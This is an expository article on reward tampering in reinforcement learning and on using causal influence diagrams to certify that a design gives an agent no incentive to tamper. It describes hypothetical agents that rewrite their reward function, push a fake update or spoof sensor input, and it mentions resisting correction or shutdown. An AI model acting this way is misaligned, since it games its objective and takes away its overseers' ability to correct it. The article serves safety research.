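# Using causal influence diagrams to certify that an agent has no incentive to tamper with its reward

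## Reward tampering and causal influence diagrams

Reward tampering occurs when an artificial agent inappropriately influences the process that supplies its reward. It can arise in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which designers express a task as a numerical reward and build an agent that seeks a high reward. An agent that could rewrite the program that computes the reward, or feed that program false data, might collect a high reward without doing the task. A causal influence diagram (CID) is a graph that shows what an agent decides, what its decision can affect and what counts as its reward. Researchers can use a CID to work out whether tampering would be a way to get more reward under a given design, and to look for designs under which it would not.

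### Intended and observed reward

The usual mathematical setting for reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step $t$, the world is in a state $S_t$ and the agent takes an action $A_t$. A fixed transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, based only on the current state and action. Every state yields a reward $R_t$, and the agent aims to maximize the expected sum of rewards over an episode of $m$ steps. An action that brings no immediate reward can therefore still be worth taking if it raises later rewards, even if the action interferes with the source of those rewards.

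The framework takes for granted that a designer can attach rewards to states in such a way that maximising the sum amounts to doing the task. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, give up this assumption. They separate the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designers have in mind, from the observed reward, the number that the agent in fact receives:

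$$R^*_t = R(S_t; \Theta_*) \qquad\qquad R_t = R(S_t; \Theta_t)$$

Here $\Theta_*$ is the intended reward function, which stays fixed, and $\Theta_t$ is the implemented reward function at step $t$, the program or model that computes reward in practice. The implemented function has a time index because a user update or an action of the agent can change it during an episode. A standard agent maximises the sum of the $R_t$, and its objective does not include $\Theta_*$.

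The reward channel is everything that turns the state of the world into the reward the agent receives: the sensors, the implemented reward function and the feedback that trains it. In a self-driving car that earns reward for reaching its destination, the channel would include the GPS receiver, the program that compares the car's position with the destination, and any updates the manufacturer sends to that program.

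### Two kinds of tampering

Everitt and colleagues classify reward tampering by the part of the channel that the agent interferes with. In reward function tampering, the agent interferes with the implemented reward function. Users hope that this function matches the intended one, or will come to match it, as long as certain conditions hold. Typically, these are that the agent does not alter the source code or interfere with the feedback that trains the function. The agent tampers with the function if it influences the function by causing one of these conditions to fail.

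Some versions of the video game Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player execute arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. A capable agent could in principle use this bug to set its score directly. Researchers often call such a direct attack on the reward "wireheading", a reference to 1950s experiments in which rats pressed a button to stimulate an electrode in their brain's pleasure centre and forgot to eat and sleep.

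When a reward function is learned from human judgements, as many are, the agent can also tamper with it through the people or data used to train it. Everitt and colleagues call this feedback tampering and count it as a form of reward function tampering. In their hypothetical example, an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer designs its own update, which replaces the reward function with one that always returns the maximum. Ward, Everitt and colleagues describe a more ordinary case, in which a content recommender trained to maximise engagement can get better feedback by making its users more emotional. They leave open whether current systems manipulate anyone.

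Input tampering falsifies the information that reaches the reward function and leaves the function itself unchanged. A reward function rarely has access to the full state of the world, so it works from observations. It gives sensible rewards only while those observations relate to the task-relevant facts in the expected way. Some variation in this relation is harmless. For example, if the agent and the reward function share a camera, the picture changes whenever the agent turns its head. The agent tampers when it pushes the relation outside its intended range. In the standard example, a self-driving car finds a bug in its positioning receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and it stops driving. Sharing observations gives some protection because an agent that blinds the reward function also blinds itself and may need the information to plan, but this disincentive disappears if the agent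 and the reward function have separate sensors.

Gaming a flawed reward function is a different failure. Suppose the car's program gives reward for every kilometre driven towards the destination and subtracts nothing for kilometres driven away from it. The car can then earn unlimited reward by going back and forth. The program runs as written and the position data are accurate, but the designers wrote the wrong rule. Protecting the reward channel would not help, and even a perfect rule would not stop an agent that could replace it. The two categories overlap, however. Everitt and colleagues describe input tampering as a special variety of gaming, since the function stays intact but receives false data. "Reward hacking" is a broader term still, which Ward and colleagues use for any case in which a system can optimise a misspecified objective without doing the intended task.

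A bare MDP does not distinguish reward tampering from other behavior. A state in which the agent has edited its reward program is just another state with a reward assigned to it. Whether an action counts as tampering depends on which part of the environment the designers regard as the reward function, and on the conditions under which they meant it to operate. Any formal treatment therefore has to start by representing the reward channel explicitly.

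### Causal models and nested counterfactuals

An agent benefits from tampering if its action can change the reward channel and that change would raise the reward. These are causal conditions, and they can be analyzed with a structural causal model, which has two kinds of variables. Exogenous variables represent background factors that the model does not explain, and their values follow a probability distribution. Each endogenous variable is a function of its direct causes, called its "parents", and an exogenous variable. All the randomness is therefore in the exogenous variables, whose values determine all the others. Drawing an arrow from each parent to the variable it affects gives a graph, which must contain no cycles.

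An everyday example comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose work on causality supplies most of this machinery. In Pearl (2001), *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a drug causes headaches, patients with headaches take aspirin, and the aspirin may change how well the drug works. Let $T$ be 1 if the patient receives the drug, $A$ be 1 if the patient takes aspirin and $R$ be 1 if the patient recovers, with 0 for the opposite in each case. The background factor $H$ is 1 for patients to whom the drug gives a headache. One possible pair of functions is

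$$A = T \times H \qquad\qquad R = T \times A$$

so that a patient takes aspirin only after a drug-induced headache, and the drug works only in combination with aspirin. Consider an untreated patient with $H = 1$. Since $T = 0$, the patient takes no aspirin and does not recover.

An intervention, written $do(X = x)$, replaces the function for $X$ with the constant $x$ and leaves every other function unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) likens this to breaking the arrows that point into $X$. Under $do(T = 1)$ the patient gets the drug, develops a headache, takes aspirin and recovers. Under $do(A = 1)$ somebody hands the patient an aspirin, but $T$ remains 0 and the patient does not recover, because effects run only forwards along the arrows. Intervening therefore differs from observing. A doctor who noticed that this patient had taken aspirin could infer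 that the patient had also had the drug, but a doctor who supplied the aspirin could not.

A variable's potential response is the value it takes under an intervention, usually written with the intervention as a subscript. For this patient, $R_{T=1} = 1$ and $R_{A=1} = 0$.

A nested counterfactual uses one potential response as the input to another. In Pearl's example, the patient doesn't receive the drug but is given as much aspirin as he or she would have taken under treatment, written $R_{A_{T=1}}$. In the hypothetical world with treatment, $A_{T=1} = 1$. Using this value in the actual world, where $T$ is still 0, gives a recovery of $0 \times 1 = 0$, so the change in aspirin has no benefit by itself.

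Suppose the second function is instead $R = A$, so that recovery depends only on the aspirin. A trial comparing treated with untreated patients would give exactly the same results as before, since in both versions a patient recovers only if $T = 1$ and $H = 1$. But the nested counterfactual is now 1, because the whole benefit of the drug passes through the aspirin. The construction is useful because it isolates the part of an effect that travels through one particular variable. Holding other variables fixed cannot do this if there is also a direct arrow from cause to effect. Computing the nested counterfactual requires knowing a good deal about the functions, since nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. Pearl shows that ordinary experiments suffice to estimate such quantities only under additional assumptions.

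In reward tampering, the agent's decision corresponds to the drug, the reward channel to the aspirin, and the reward to recovery. The nested counterfactual is the reward the agent would get if the channel were as it would have been under a different decision, with everything else unchanged.

### Causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram is a directed acyclic causal graph that includes an agent. It has three types of node. Decision nodes, usually drawn as squares, represent the agent's choices. Utility nodes, usually diamonds, represent what the agent maximises, which in reinforcement learning is the rewards. Chance nodes, drawn round, represent everything else. An arrow into a chance or utility node denotes causal influence. An arrow into a decision node, usually dotted, is an information link from something the agent knows when it decides.

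*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a machine learning system that recommends a daily calorie intake. The decision is the recommendation and the utility is the user's fitness. Fitness depends on the recommendation and on physical activity, which the system cannot measure. Instead, it receives a step count from a fitness tracker. The diagram has causal arrows from activity to step count, from activity to fitness and from recommendation to fitness, and an information link from step count to recommendation. There is no link from activity to recommendation because the system must use step count as a proxy.

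A missing arrow in a causal influence diagram makes a stronger claim than an arrow does, because it rules out any direct influence between two variables. An arrow means only that one variable can depend directly on another, since the function behind it might ignore that input. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) model an AI weather reporter whose developers never observe whether the sun was shining. Their diagram has no arrow from sunshine to utility because feedback on the reporter's answers cannot depend directly on the sunshine.

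All arrows except the information links must be causal, whereas older influence diagrams only had to be partly causal downstream of the decision. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) constructs two diagrams that agree on every probability under every policy, but one omits a real causal arrow from a variable to the utility. Only the complete diagram correctly shows whether the agent has a reason to control that variable.

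A structural causal influence model (SCIM) supplies the numbers that the graph lacks. It consists of a CID, a set of exogenous variables with a probability distribution, and a function for every node except the decisions. Earlier work attached conditional probabilities to the nodes instead, which is enough to calculate expected utility but does not in general determine nested counterfactuals. The agent selects the function for the decision node. This function, called the policy, maps the information available at the decision, plus a random element if the agent randomises, to a choice. Once the policy is fixed, the SCIM becomes an ordinary structural causal model, and interventions and counterfactuals have the same meaning as in the aspirin example.

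An optimal policy $\pi^*$ maximises $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\mathcal{U}]$, the expected sum of the utility nodes when the agent follows policy $\pi$. There can be more than one optimal policy. In *Causality: A Brief Introduction*, Hammond, Everitt and colleagues describe a man who wants green grass and sees whether it is raining before he decides whether to turn on the sprinkler. He must turn it on when it is dry, but when it rains either choice is optimal because the grass turns green anyway. Claims about what an optimal agent has reason to do must allow for such ties.

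The definitions in *Agent Incentives* apply only to diagrams with a single decision. They can cover an MDP by treating the choice of a whole policy as one decision, but analyses of reward tampering often draw a separate decision node for each time step.

### Origins of the method

Decision analysts developed influence diagrams in the 1970s and 1980s to help people make better decisions. Causal modelling developed separately, beginning with the work of the biologist Sewall Wright in the 1920s and taking its present form largely through Pearl. The statistician Philip Dawid proposed an early version of the SCIM in 2002. The 2019 paper by Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, all then at the AI company DeepMind, used causal diagrams to infer which variables an agent has an incentive to observe or control. *Agent Incentives* calls this an inversion of perspective, because the diagrams now serve to predict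 the behaviour of a system trained to optimise an objective rather than to advise a decision-maker. According to the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research centre at Oxford, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt founded a working group on the subject in late 2020. *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, by Everitt, Carey and colleagues, reports an early result that several known remedies for reward tampering, devised without causal analysis, all cut causal links in a way that removes the incentive to tamper.

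### What it means to certify a design

Everitt and colleagues look for designs in which an agent would gain nothing by tampering with its reward. The more obvious defence is to isolate or encrypt the reward channel, but they do not expect this to work indefinitely, since a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most barriers.

Certifying a design here means showing that its diagram admits no instrumental control incentive on the reward channel. An agent has such an incentive on a variable if it can influence the variable and that influence changes its utility. The certificate depends only on the graph, so it holds for all functions and probabilities that fit the graph, however well the agent plans. The incentive is absent if no causal path leads from the decision through the channel to the reward, but the existence of such a path shows only that the incentive may be present, since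 tampering might still bring no gain under the actual functions.

The certificate rules out tampering as a means to reward, but not as a side effect. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, uses a separate term, "impact incentive", for an agent's tendency to influence a variable, whether to gain utility or as a side effect. The certificate also covers only the objective in the diagram. Everitt and colleagues limit their analysis to outer alignment, the question of whether the training objective is the right one, and do not address whether the trained system will pursue it.

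To certify a design, the designers first state the incentive it must exclude. For the self-driving car, this might be an incentive to alter the position reading on which its reward depends. They then diagram the process that produces the reward, with the sensors, the reward function and its updates as separate nodes, and look for a path from the car's decisions through the position reading to the reward. If they find one, they change the objective and redraw the diagram until no such path remains. Finally, they examine what they cannot determine from the diagram alone, including whether the car might still disturb the reading as a side effect, whether the diagram matches the real vehicle, and whether the trained system pursues the objective they drew.

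## The test for an instrumental control incentive

A certificate rules out an instrumental control incentive (ICI) on the reward channel. The concept formalizes the idea of an instrumental goal, something an agent brings about because it helps to achieve something else. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) describe a robot that has to fetch coffee. The robot also has reason to acquire coffee beans, operate the espresso machine and resist being switched off before the coffee arrives, although none of these is its final goal.

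### Definition

Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, introduced the concept under the name "control incentive". The word "instrumental" came later, to distinguish it from influence that an agent exerts only as a side effect. *Agent Incentives* defines the ICI for a SCIM with a single decision $D$. There is an ICI on a variable $X$ in the decision context $\mathbf{pa}_D$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, some alternative decision $d$ gives

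$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,\mathcal{U} - \mathcal{U}_{X_d} \mid \mathbf{pa}_D\,] \;\neq\; 0$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- $\mathcal{U}$ is the agent's total reward.
- $\mathbf{pa}_D$ is the decision context, the values of everything the agent observes before it decides.
- $\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,\cdot \mid \mathbf{pa}_D\,]$ is an expected value, given that the agent follows $\pi^*$ and has made those observations.
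- $X_d$ is the value that $X$ would take if the agent chose $d$.
- $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$ is a nested counterfactual, the reward that would result if $X$ took the value $X_d$ while the agent's actual decision stayed in force.

The condition compares the reward an optimal agent expects with the reward it would expect if $X$ alone took the value it would have had under decision $d$. If the two differ, part of the decision's effect on the reward passes through $X$. Pearl calls such a difference a "natural indirect effect".

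### A two-action example

Consider an agent with two possible actions and a register that determines how its reward is calculated. "Work" completes the task and leaves the register honest. "Tamper" leaves the task undone and overwrites the register. Let $S$ be 1 if the task is complete and 0 if not, and let $C$ be the state of the register. The reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} S & \text{if } C \text{ is honest} \\ 10 & \text{if } C \text{ is overwritten} \end{cases}$$

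The diagram has arrows from the decision to $S$ and to $C$, and from each of these to $R$. The agent observes nothing before it acts, so the decision context is empty.

Working earns 1 and tampering earns 10, so the optimal agent tampers. The test for an ICI on the register keeps the decision at "tamper" but gives the register the state it would have had under "work". The task is still undone, so $S = 0$, and the untampered register turns this into a reward of 0. Since 0 differs from the 10 that tampering earns, there is an ICI on the register.

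The same calculation, however, shows no ICI on the task. If the agent had worked, $S$ would have been 1, but the reward would still have been 10, because an overwritten register gives a reward of 10 whatever the value of $S$. Under this rule, an optimal agent has no reason to do the task.

The rule can be changed in two ways. In the first, the reward is $S$ whatever the state of the register. In the second, an overwritten register gives a reward of 0 instead of 10, perhaps because a monitoring program cancels the reward when it detects interference. The table gives the results for all three rules. The last two columns show the reward when one variable takes the value it would have had under the action the agent did not choose.

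| Reward if the register is overwritten | Optimal action | Reward | Reward with the register changed | Reward with the task changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Tamper | 10 | 0 (ICI) | 10 (no ICI) |
| $S$ | Work | 1 | 1 (no ICI) | 0 (ICI) |
| 0 | Work | 1 | 0 (ICI) | 0 (ICI) |

The rule in the middle row has the incentives designers would want, because it gives the agent a reason to influence the task but not the register. Certification therefore concerns particular variables. A design with no instrumental control incentive on any variable would leave the agent indifferent between its actions.

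Under the rule in the bottom row, the agent works, but the ICI on the register remains because the agent now has a reason to keep the register intact. Because the definition uses $\neq$, it covers a reason to protect a variable as well as a reason to corrupt it. A penalty for tampering can therefore change what an optimal agent does without removing the ICI. An incentive to protect the register may also be harmful, since an agent that gains by keeping its register in a particular state might also gain by resisting a legitimate correction.

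The decision context matters when the agent's opportunities vary. Under the original rule, for example, a lock might sometimes protect the register, with the agent able to see whether it is on. With the lock on, "tamper" would leave the register honest and the task undone, so the agent works. Because the register would be honest under either action, there is no ICI on it. With the lock off, the earlier calculation applies and there is an ICI. Someone who examined the agent only with the lock on would miss it.

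Because the definition requires its condition to hold for every optimal policy, there may be no ICI on the register even when some optimal agents would tamper with it. Suppose that an overwritten register pays exactly 1, so that working and tampering are equally good. An agent that tampers depends on the state of the register, since an honest register would give it 0, but an agent that works gets 1 whether the register is honest or overwritten. One optimal policy therefore makes no use of the register, so by the definition there is no ICI on it. A designer who calculated ICIs from known functions would have to check for such ties. The proof below shows why certification from the graph avoids this problem.

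Carey extends the definition from a single variable to a set of variables, which helps when a channel contains duplicate parts. Suppose "tamper" overwrites two registers, and the reward is 10 if either is overwritten and $S$ otherwise. Restoring one register leaves the reward at 10, so neither register has an ICI by itself. Restoring both lowers the reward to 0, so the pair has an ICI. Testing the components of a reward channel one at a time with the numerical definition could therefore make the channel look safe when it isn't.

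### The graphical criterion

In practice, designers rarely know all the functions and probabilities that these calculations need. The graphical criterion requires only the diagram. A diagram "admits" an ICI on $X$ if some choice of functions and probabilities that fits the diagram would produce one. The theorem, in Carey's thesis as in *Agent Incentives*, is that a diagram with a single decision admits an ICI on $X$ if and only if it contains a directed path

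$$D \dashrightarrow X \dashrightarrow U$$

from the decision, through $X$, to some utility node $U$. Every arrow on the path must point forwards. For a set of variables, the path has to pass through at least one member. Problems with several decisions in sequence need an extension of the theorem.

The theorem states that the criterion is sound and complete. Soundness, which a certificate relies on, means that if there is no such path, there is no ICI. Completeness means that if there is such a path, at least one model that fits the diagram has an ICI.

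The proof of soundness compares the two rewards in the definition for each possible value $\varepsilon$ of the exogenous variables. The proof assumes that the diagram has no directed path from $D$ through $X$ to a utility node $U$. Then there is either no directed path from $D$ to $X$ or none from $X$ to $U$, since the two together would form such a path.

1. Suppose there is no directed path from $D$ to $X$. Then no function that helps to determine $X$ depends on the decision, directly or indirectly, and $X_d(\varepsilon) = X(\varepsilon)$. Setting $X$ to $X_d$ means setting it to the value it already has, which changes nothing. Hence $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}(\varepsilon) = \mathcal{U}(\varepsilon)$.
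2. Suppose instead there is no directed path from $X$ to any utility node. Then no intervention on $X$ can change the reward, including the intervention that sets $X$ to $X_d$. Again $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}(\varepsilon) = \mathcal{U}(\varepsilon)$.
3. The two rewards are therefore equal for every $\varepsilon$. Averaging over the values of $\varepsilon$ that are possible given the agent's observations yields equal expectations, so the inequality in the definition fails and there is no ICI.

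Only the last step involves expectations, and no step assumes that the policy is optimal. If the path is missing, then under any policy, for any alternative decision and in any circumstances, the reward is the same as it would be if $X$ had responded to that alternative. This is stronger than the absence of an ICI, and it also handles the tie. In the tied example a path runs through the register, so the diagram fails the test even though there is no incentive under the definition. When a diagram passes, no optimal policy gains through the register. The same argument applies to the pair of registers, because both lie on paths to the reward.

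The first two steps correspond to two ways of making a design pass. Engineers can cut the path from the decision to the register by isolating the register so that no action affects it. Or they can cut the path from the register to the reward by changing what the agent maximises, as in the rule that always gives a reward of $S$. Changing the objective does not depend on a barrier that a capable agent might get around, because the agent gains nothing by altering the register even though it still can.

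For completeness, Carey constructs a model with an ICI from any diagram that has a suitable path. Label the nodes along the path

$$D = Z_0 \to Z_1 \to \dots \to Z_n = U$$

where $X$ is one of the nodes after $Z_0$. Let the decision be 0 or 1, let every later node on the path copy the node before it, and set every variable off the path to 0. The reward then equals the decision, so the only optimal choice is 1, which earns 1. Under the alternative decision 0, $X$ would have been 0. Setting $X$ to 0 while the agent still chooses 1 sends a 0 down the rest of the path, and the reward falls to 0. The two rewards in the definition are 1 and 0, so there is an ICI.

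The criterion is complete, so no other test based on the diagram alone could correctly certify more designs. Whenever the criterion fails to rule out an incentive, that incentive exists in some model consistent with the diagram, and only more information about the functions could rule it out.

A diagram can therefore rule out an ICI but can never show that one is present. In the two-action example, under the original rule, a path runs from the decision through the task to the reward. The diagram therefore admits an ICI on the task, but the agent had none in the calculation because tampering made the task irrelevant. Similarly, a reward program might read the register but ignore its value. A cautious engineer would still draw the arrow, and the design would fail the test even though tampering would gain nothing.

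Carey notes that nobody has established how often such false alarms occur, where the diagram admits an incentive that is not present, and suggests that the answer might resemble a known result about statistical dependence. If a causal graph allows two variables to be dependent, they are dependent in almost all models that fit the graph, because independence would require the numbers to cancel exactly. If the same holds for ICIs, a path would be strong evidence of an incentive. But the example gives some reason to doubt the comparison, since the missing incentive on the task did not depend on an exact cancellation and would still be missing if the overwritten register yielded 9 or 11.

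The criterion also doesn't measure how strong an incentive is. The diagram contains the same path whether a register changes the reward by a millionth or multiplies it by ten. Measuring the strength is harder than detecting a possible path because it requires a value for the nested counterfactual, which experiments alone do not provide. Carey considers this a small concern for the graphical test, which never computes the counterfactual, but a larger one for anyone who wants to measure the incentive's strength.

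The information the test does require is often easier to obtain. Carey points out that many of the relevant causal links follow directly from the designers' choices about the agent and its objective. An engineer can know that a reward program reads a certain sensor without knowing how often the sensor fails. The engineer also does not have to inspect the agent. In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues say that incentive analysis in general has the advantage of not requiring a full understanding of a system's internal workings.

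### Value of control and the intervention incentive

Decision analysts already had a related concept, the value of control. A variable $X$ has positive value of control if the agent could expect more reward when allowed to choose the function that determines $X$ as well as its own policy:

$$\max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\,\mathcal{U}\,] \;<\; \max_{\pi,\, g} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\,\mathcal{U}_{g}\,]$$

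Here $g$ is a new function for $X$, with the same inputs as the old one. In 2019, Everitt and colleagues called this an "intervention incentive" and used it as their first formal account of what an agent has an incentive to influence.

The graphical criterion for an intervention incentive on $X$ is a directed path from $X$ to a utility node in a reduced diagram, which leaves out information links that are of no use to the agent. Suppose the system that recommends a calorie intake from a step count also receives an estimate of walking distance, calculated from the steps alone. The estimate adds nothing to the step count, so the reduced diagram omits its information link. The link from the step count stays, and a path runs from the step count through the recommendation to the user's fitness. The diagram therefore admits an intervention incentive on the step count, because the system could make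 better recommendations if the count tracked physical activity more closely.

But the system cannot alter the step count. The diagram has no arrow from the recommendation to the fitness tracker, so there is no ICI. An intervention incentive exists for anything the agent would change if it could, whereas an ICI also requires that the agent's decision be able to change it. Carey and colleagues consider the lack of this requirement the main shortcoming of the 2019 analysis. By the 2019 standard, a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if it has no means of doing so.

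An example that illustrates the difference is a lecturer who cares about students' test results and decides whether to put a lecture online. Putting it online affects attendance, which affects the results. Student illness also affects attendance, so the lecturer could benefit from controlling illness, but the decision has no influence on it. The diagram therefore admits an ICI on attendance and on the results, but not on illness.

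The extra requirement keeps designs from failing certification needlessly. Suppose the agent in the two-action example can no longer tamper and can only work or rest, with the register honest in both cases. The register still has positive value of control under the original rule, since the agent would get 10 instead of 1 if it could set the register to "overwritten". But there is no ICI because neither action affects the register, so the engineers have nothing to fix if they are right about the available actions.

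An agent can also have an ICI on a variable whose value of control is zero. When the agent has the option to tamper, it already gets 10, and choosing the register's function would gain it nothing more. This disagreement appears only when the value of control is calculated with particular numbers. On the graph, any variable that admits an ICI also admits positive value of control, because a path from the decision through $X$ to the reward includes a path from $X$ to the reward. The older criterion would therefore also be safe for certification, but it would reject many designs because of variables their agents cannot influence.

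### Intention

An agent that overwrites its register to get 10 appears to do so intentionally. Ward and colleagues formalize intention in a way that leads to the same graphical test. Informally, an agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would be just as good with that outcome guaranteed. For example, Alice waters her plants so that they will grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, not watering them would be just as good for her, so she intends to make them grow.

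The account separates intended effects from side effects. Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would not want to start the fire if he were sure to get the insurance money anyway, so he intends to get the money. He would still want to start it if the car were sure to burn anyway, so destroying the car is a side effect. In a diagram of Bob's decision, arrows run from the fire to the insurance and from the insurance to his utility. An arrow also runs from the fire to the car, but none runs from the car to his utility, so Bob has no ICI on the car even though his fire destroys it. Carey's concept of an impact incentive would cover the car.

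In the original two-action example, tampering gives a reward of 10 and working gives 1, so the agent tampers. If the register were sure to be overwritten even when the agent worked, working would also give 10, so the agent intends to overwrite the register. If the task were sure to remain undone even when the agent worked, working would give 0 and the agent would still prefer to tamper, so leaving the task undone is only a side effect of tampering.

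Sometimes no single outcome explains a choice. Alice might donate to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to reduce her taxes, but keep the money if she could get only one of these benefits. Ward and colleagues therefore look for a set of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would together make the alternative as good, and they require that no smaller set would do. This requirement excludes irrelevant effects, such as the charity newsletter that Alice starts to receive. The agent that loses its reward when the register is overwritten also has more than one reason for working. Tampering would match the reward of 1 for working only if the register were sure to stay accurate and the task were sure to get done, so the agent intends both.

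Carey writes the idea in terms of variables and adds a mirror image of it. Let $\pi^*$ be the policy the agent chose and $\pi'$ a worse one, and let $Z$ be a set of variables, with $Z_{\pi}$ the values they take under policy $\pi$. The agent has additive or subtractive intent to influence the variables in $Z$ if $Z$ is a smallest set for which the corresponding inequality holds:

$$\text{additive:} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[\,\mathcal{U}_{Z_{\pi^*}}] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,\mathcal{U}\,]$$

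$$\text{subtractive:} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,\mathcal{U}_{Z_{\pi'}}] \;\leq\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[\,\mathcal{U}\,]$$

We test for additive intent by giving the worse policy the better policy's influence on $Z$ and checking whether it then does as well. We test for subtractive intent by removing that influence from the better policy and checking whether its advantage disappears. In the original example, working with an overwritten register yields a reward of 10, the same as tampering. Tampering yields 0 if the register stays accurate, which is less than the 1 for working. The agent therefore has both kinds of intent to influence the register.

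Subtractive intent is closer to the ICI, since both start from the optimal policy and change what happens to a variable. The ICI, however, requires only that the reward change by any amount, whereas intent requires a change large enough to close the reward gap between the policies. Suppose that working earns 10 for the task and 1 more because it happens to switch on a light that the reward program rewards, while resting earns 2. Working yields 11 in total but would yield 10 with the light off, so there is an ICI on the light. But the task alone explains the choice, since resting would yield 12 if the task were sure to get done. The agent therefore does not intend to switch on the light under either definition of intent. An engineer worried about small influences on a reward channel would therefore want to use the ICI.

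All three concepts nonetheless have the same graphical criterion. Ward and colleagues proved this for their definition, and Carey extended the result to subtractive intent. As in the proof above, if no path runs from the decision through a variable to the reward, replacing the variable's value with its value under another policy makes no difference to the reward. Adding the variable to a set $Z$ then cannot help satisfy either inequality, so a smallest set never contains it. A design that passes the test for an ICI on the register therefore also excludes any intent, in this sense, to influence it.

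Ward and colleagues built on a definition of intention in causal models that Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner proposed in 2018. One fault they found is that the earlier definition lets an agent intend an outcome it does not believe it can influence. The 2019 intervention incentive had a similar fault, and both definitions were corrected by requiring a causal path from the decision to the variable.

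The causal model for an ICI describes the actual environment, whereas the model for intention usually describes the environment as the agent believes it to be. Ward and colleagues use a standard philosophical example in which Louis, on his way to kill his uncle, loses control of his car and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian, because he did not know who the pedestrian was. Likewise, an agent that did not know its register affected its reward could have an ICI on the register without intending to overwrite it. Conversely, an agent that wrongly believed overwriting the register would increase its reward could intend to tamper even though the true diagram of its design passes the test.

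## Drawing the diagram of a reward process

Before applying the path test, an engineer has to decide which parts of the reward channel get their own nodes, how to represent time, which arrows to draw and what counts as the agent. Any of these choices can change the result. Everitt and colleagues illustrate most of them with a gridworld, a simulated grid of square cells where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds.

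### The rocks-and-diamonds gridworld

The agent moves a rock or a diamond by walking towards it from a neighbouring cell. Its task is to bring diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. Its reward at step $t$ is

$$R_t = \#\text{diamonds in goal area} - \#\text{rocks in goal area}$$

The agent collects this amount at every step, so a diamond that arrives early earns more in total than one that arrives late.

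The diagram has a separate node for each variable at each time step. A single state node and a single action node would form a cycle, because each affects the other, and a causal influence diagram cannot contain cycles. Everitt and colleagues draw three steps, with states $S_1$, $S_2$ and $S_3$, a reward for each state, and actions $A_1$ and $A_2$. Arrows run from $S_t$ and $A_t$ to $S_{t+1}$ and from $S_t$ to $R_t$, and an information link runs from $S_t$ to $A_t$.

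Three steps are enough to show an immediate and a delayed effect of the first action, although real episodes are much longer. An engineer may need more steps if influence passes through a long chain of variables, each taking a step to affect the next, because a short diagram could end before the chain reaches the reward.

If the agent does not know a rule of its world, the engineer adds a hidden node for that rule. Arrows run from this node to the states or rewards the rule governs, but no information link runs from it to the actions. Each action then needs information links from all earlier states, actions and rewards, since these are the agent's evidence about the rule.

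A model can describe one period and let it recur instead of copying every variable for each step. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) extends the SCIM in this way. Its models have open inputs, so the output of one period can feed the next, and they can include the process by which an agent forms its memories. Benthall and Lujan developed the method mainly for economics. The published analyses of reward tampering use diagrams with the steps written out.

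In the plain gridworld diagram, every path from $A_1$ to a reward runs through the state nodes. If the program that computes the reward is part of the world, the state nodes include it without showing it separately, so the test cannot distinguish a reason to move diamonds from a reason to rewrite the program.

### A node for the reward function

Everitt and colleagues separate the two by giving the implemented reward function its own node, $\Theta_t$, at each step. They call the result an MDP with a modifiable implemented reward function. The reward $R_t$ now has arrows from both $S_t$ and $\Theta_t$. Four arrows run into $\Theta_{t+1}$. One comes from $\Theta_t$, because the function usually persists, and another from the intended reward function $\Theta_*$, because the user may correct the implemented one. The other two come from $S_t$ and $A_t$, because the agent may be able to change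 the implemented function.

In the gridworld version, the function consists of two numbers, one for diamonds and one for rocks:

$$R_t = \Theta_{\text{diamond},t} \cdot (\#\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \Theta_{\text{rock},t} \cdot (\#\text{rocks in goal area})$$

Each number has a tile on the grid, and it switches between $-1$ and $+1$ when the agent stands on that tile. Another tile represents the user. When the agent visits it, the numbers are set to their intended values of $+1$ for diamonds and $-1$ for rocks. The numbers start out reversed, so the agent gets reward for rocks. The designers expect the reward function to become correct as long as the agent doesn't walk around the user or step on the number tiles.

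The table gives the reward per step for different contents of the goal area.

| Reward function | One diamond | One rock | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial (diamond $-1$, rock $+1$) | $-1$ | 1 | 0 |
| Intended (diamond $+1$, rock $-1$) | 1 | $-1$ | 0 |
| After tampering (both $+1$) | 1 | 1 | 2 |

An optimal standard agent sets both numbers to $+1$ and then collects rocks and diamonds. From the initial setting, it only has to step on the diamond tile once and avoid the user.

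The diagram shows this possibility without any of the numbers. Two paths lead from the first action through the reward function to a reward:

$$A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2 \qquad\qquad A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to \Theta_3 \to R_3$$

The designers want the first action to affect the rewards only through the state. It should change $S_2$, which determines $R_2$ directly and influences $R_3$ through $S_3$. Everitt and colleagues conclude that a standard agent may have an instrumental goal to tamper with its reward function. The agent has no such goal if the initial function already gives the maximum reward in every state, since it would gain nothing by changing the function.

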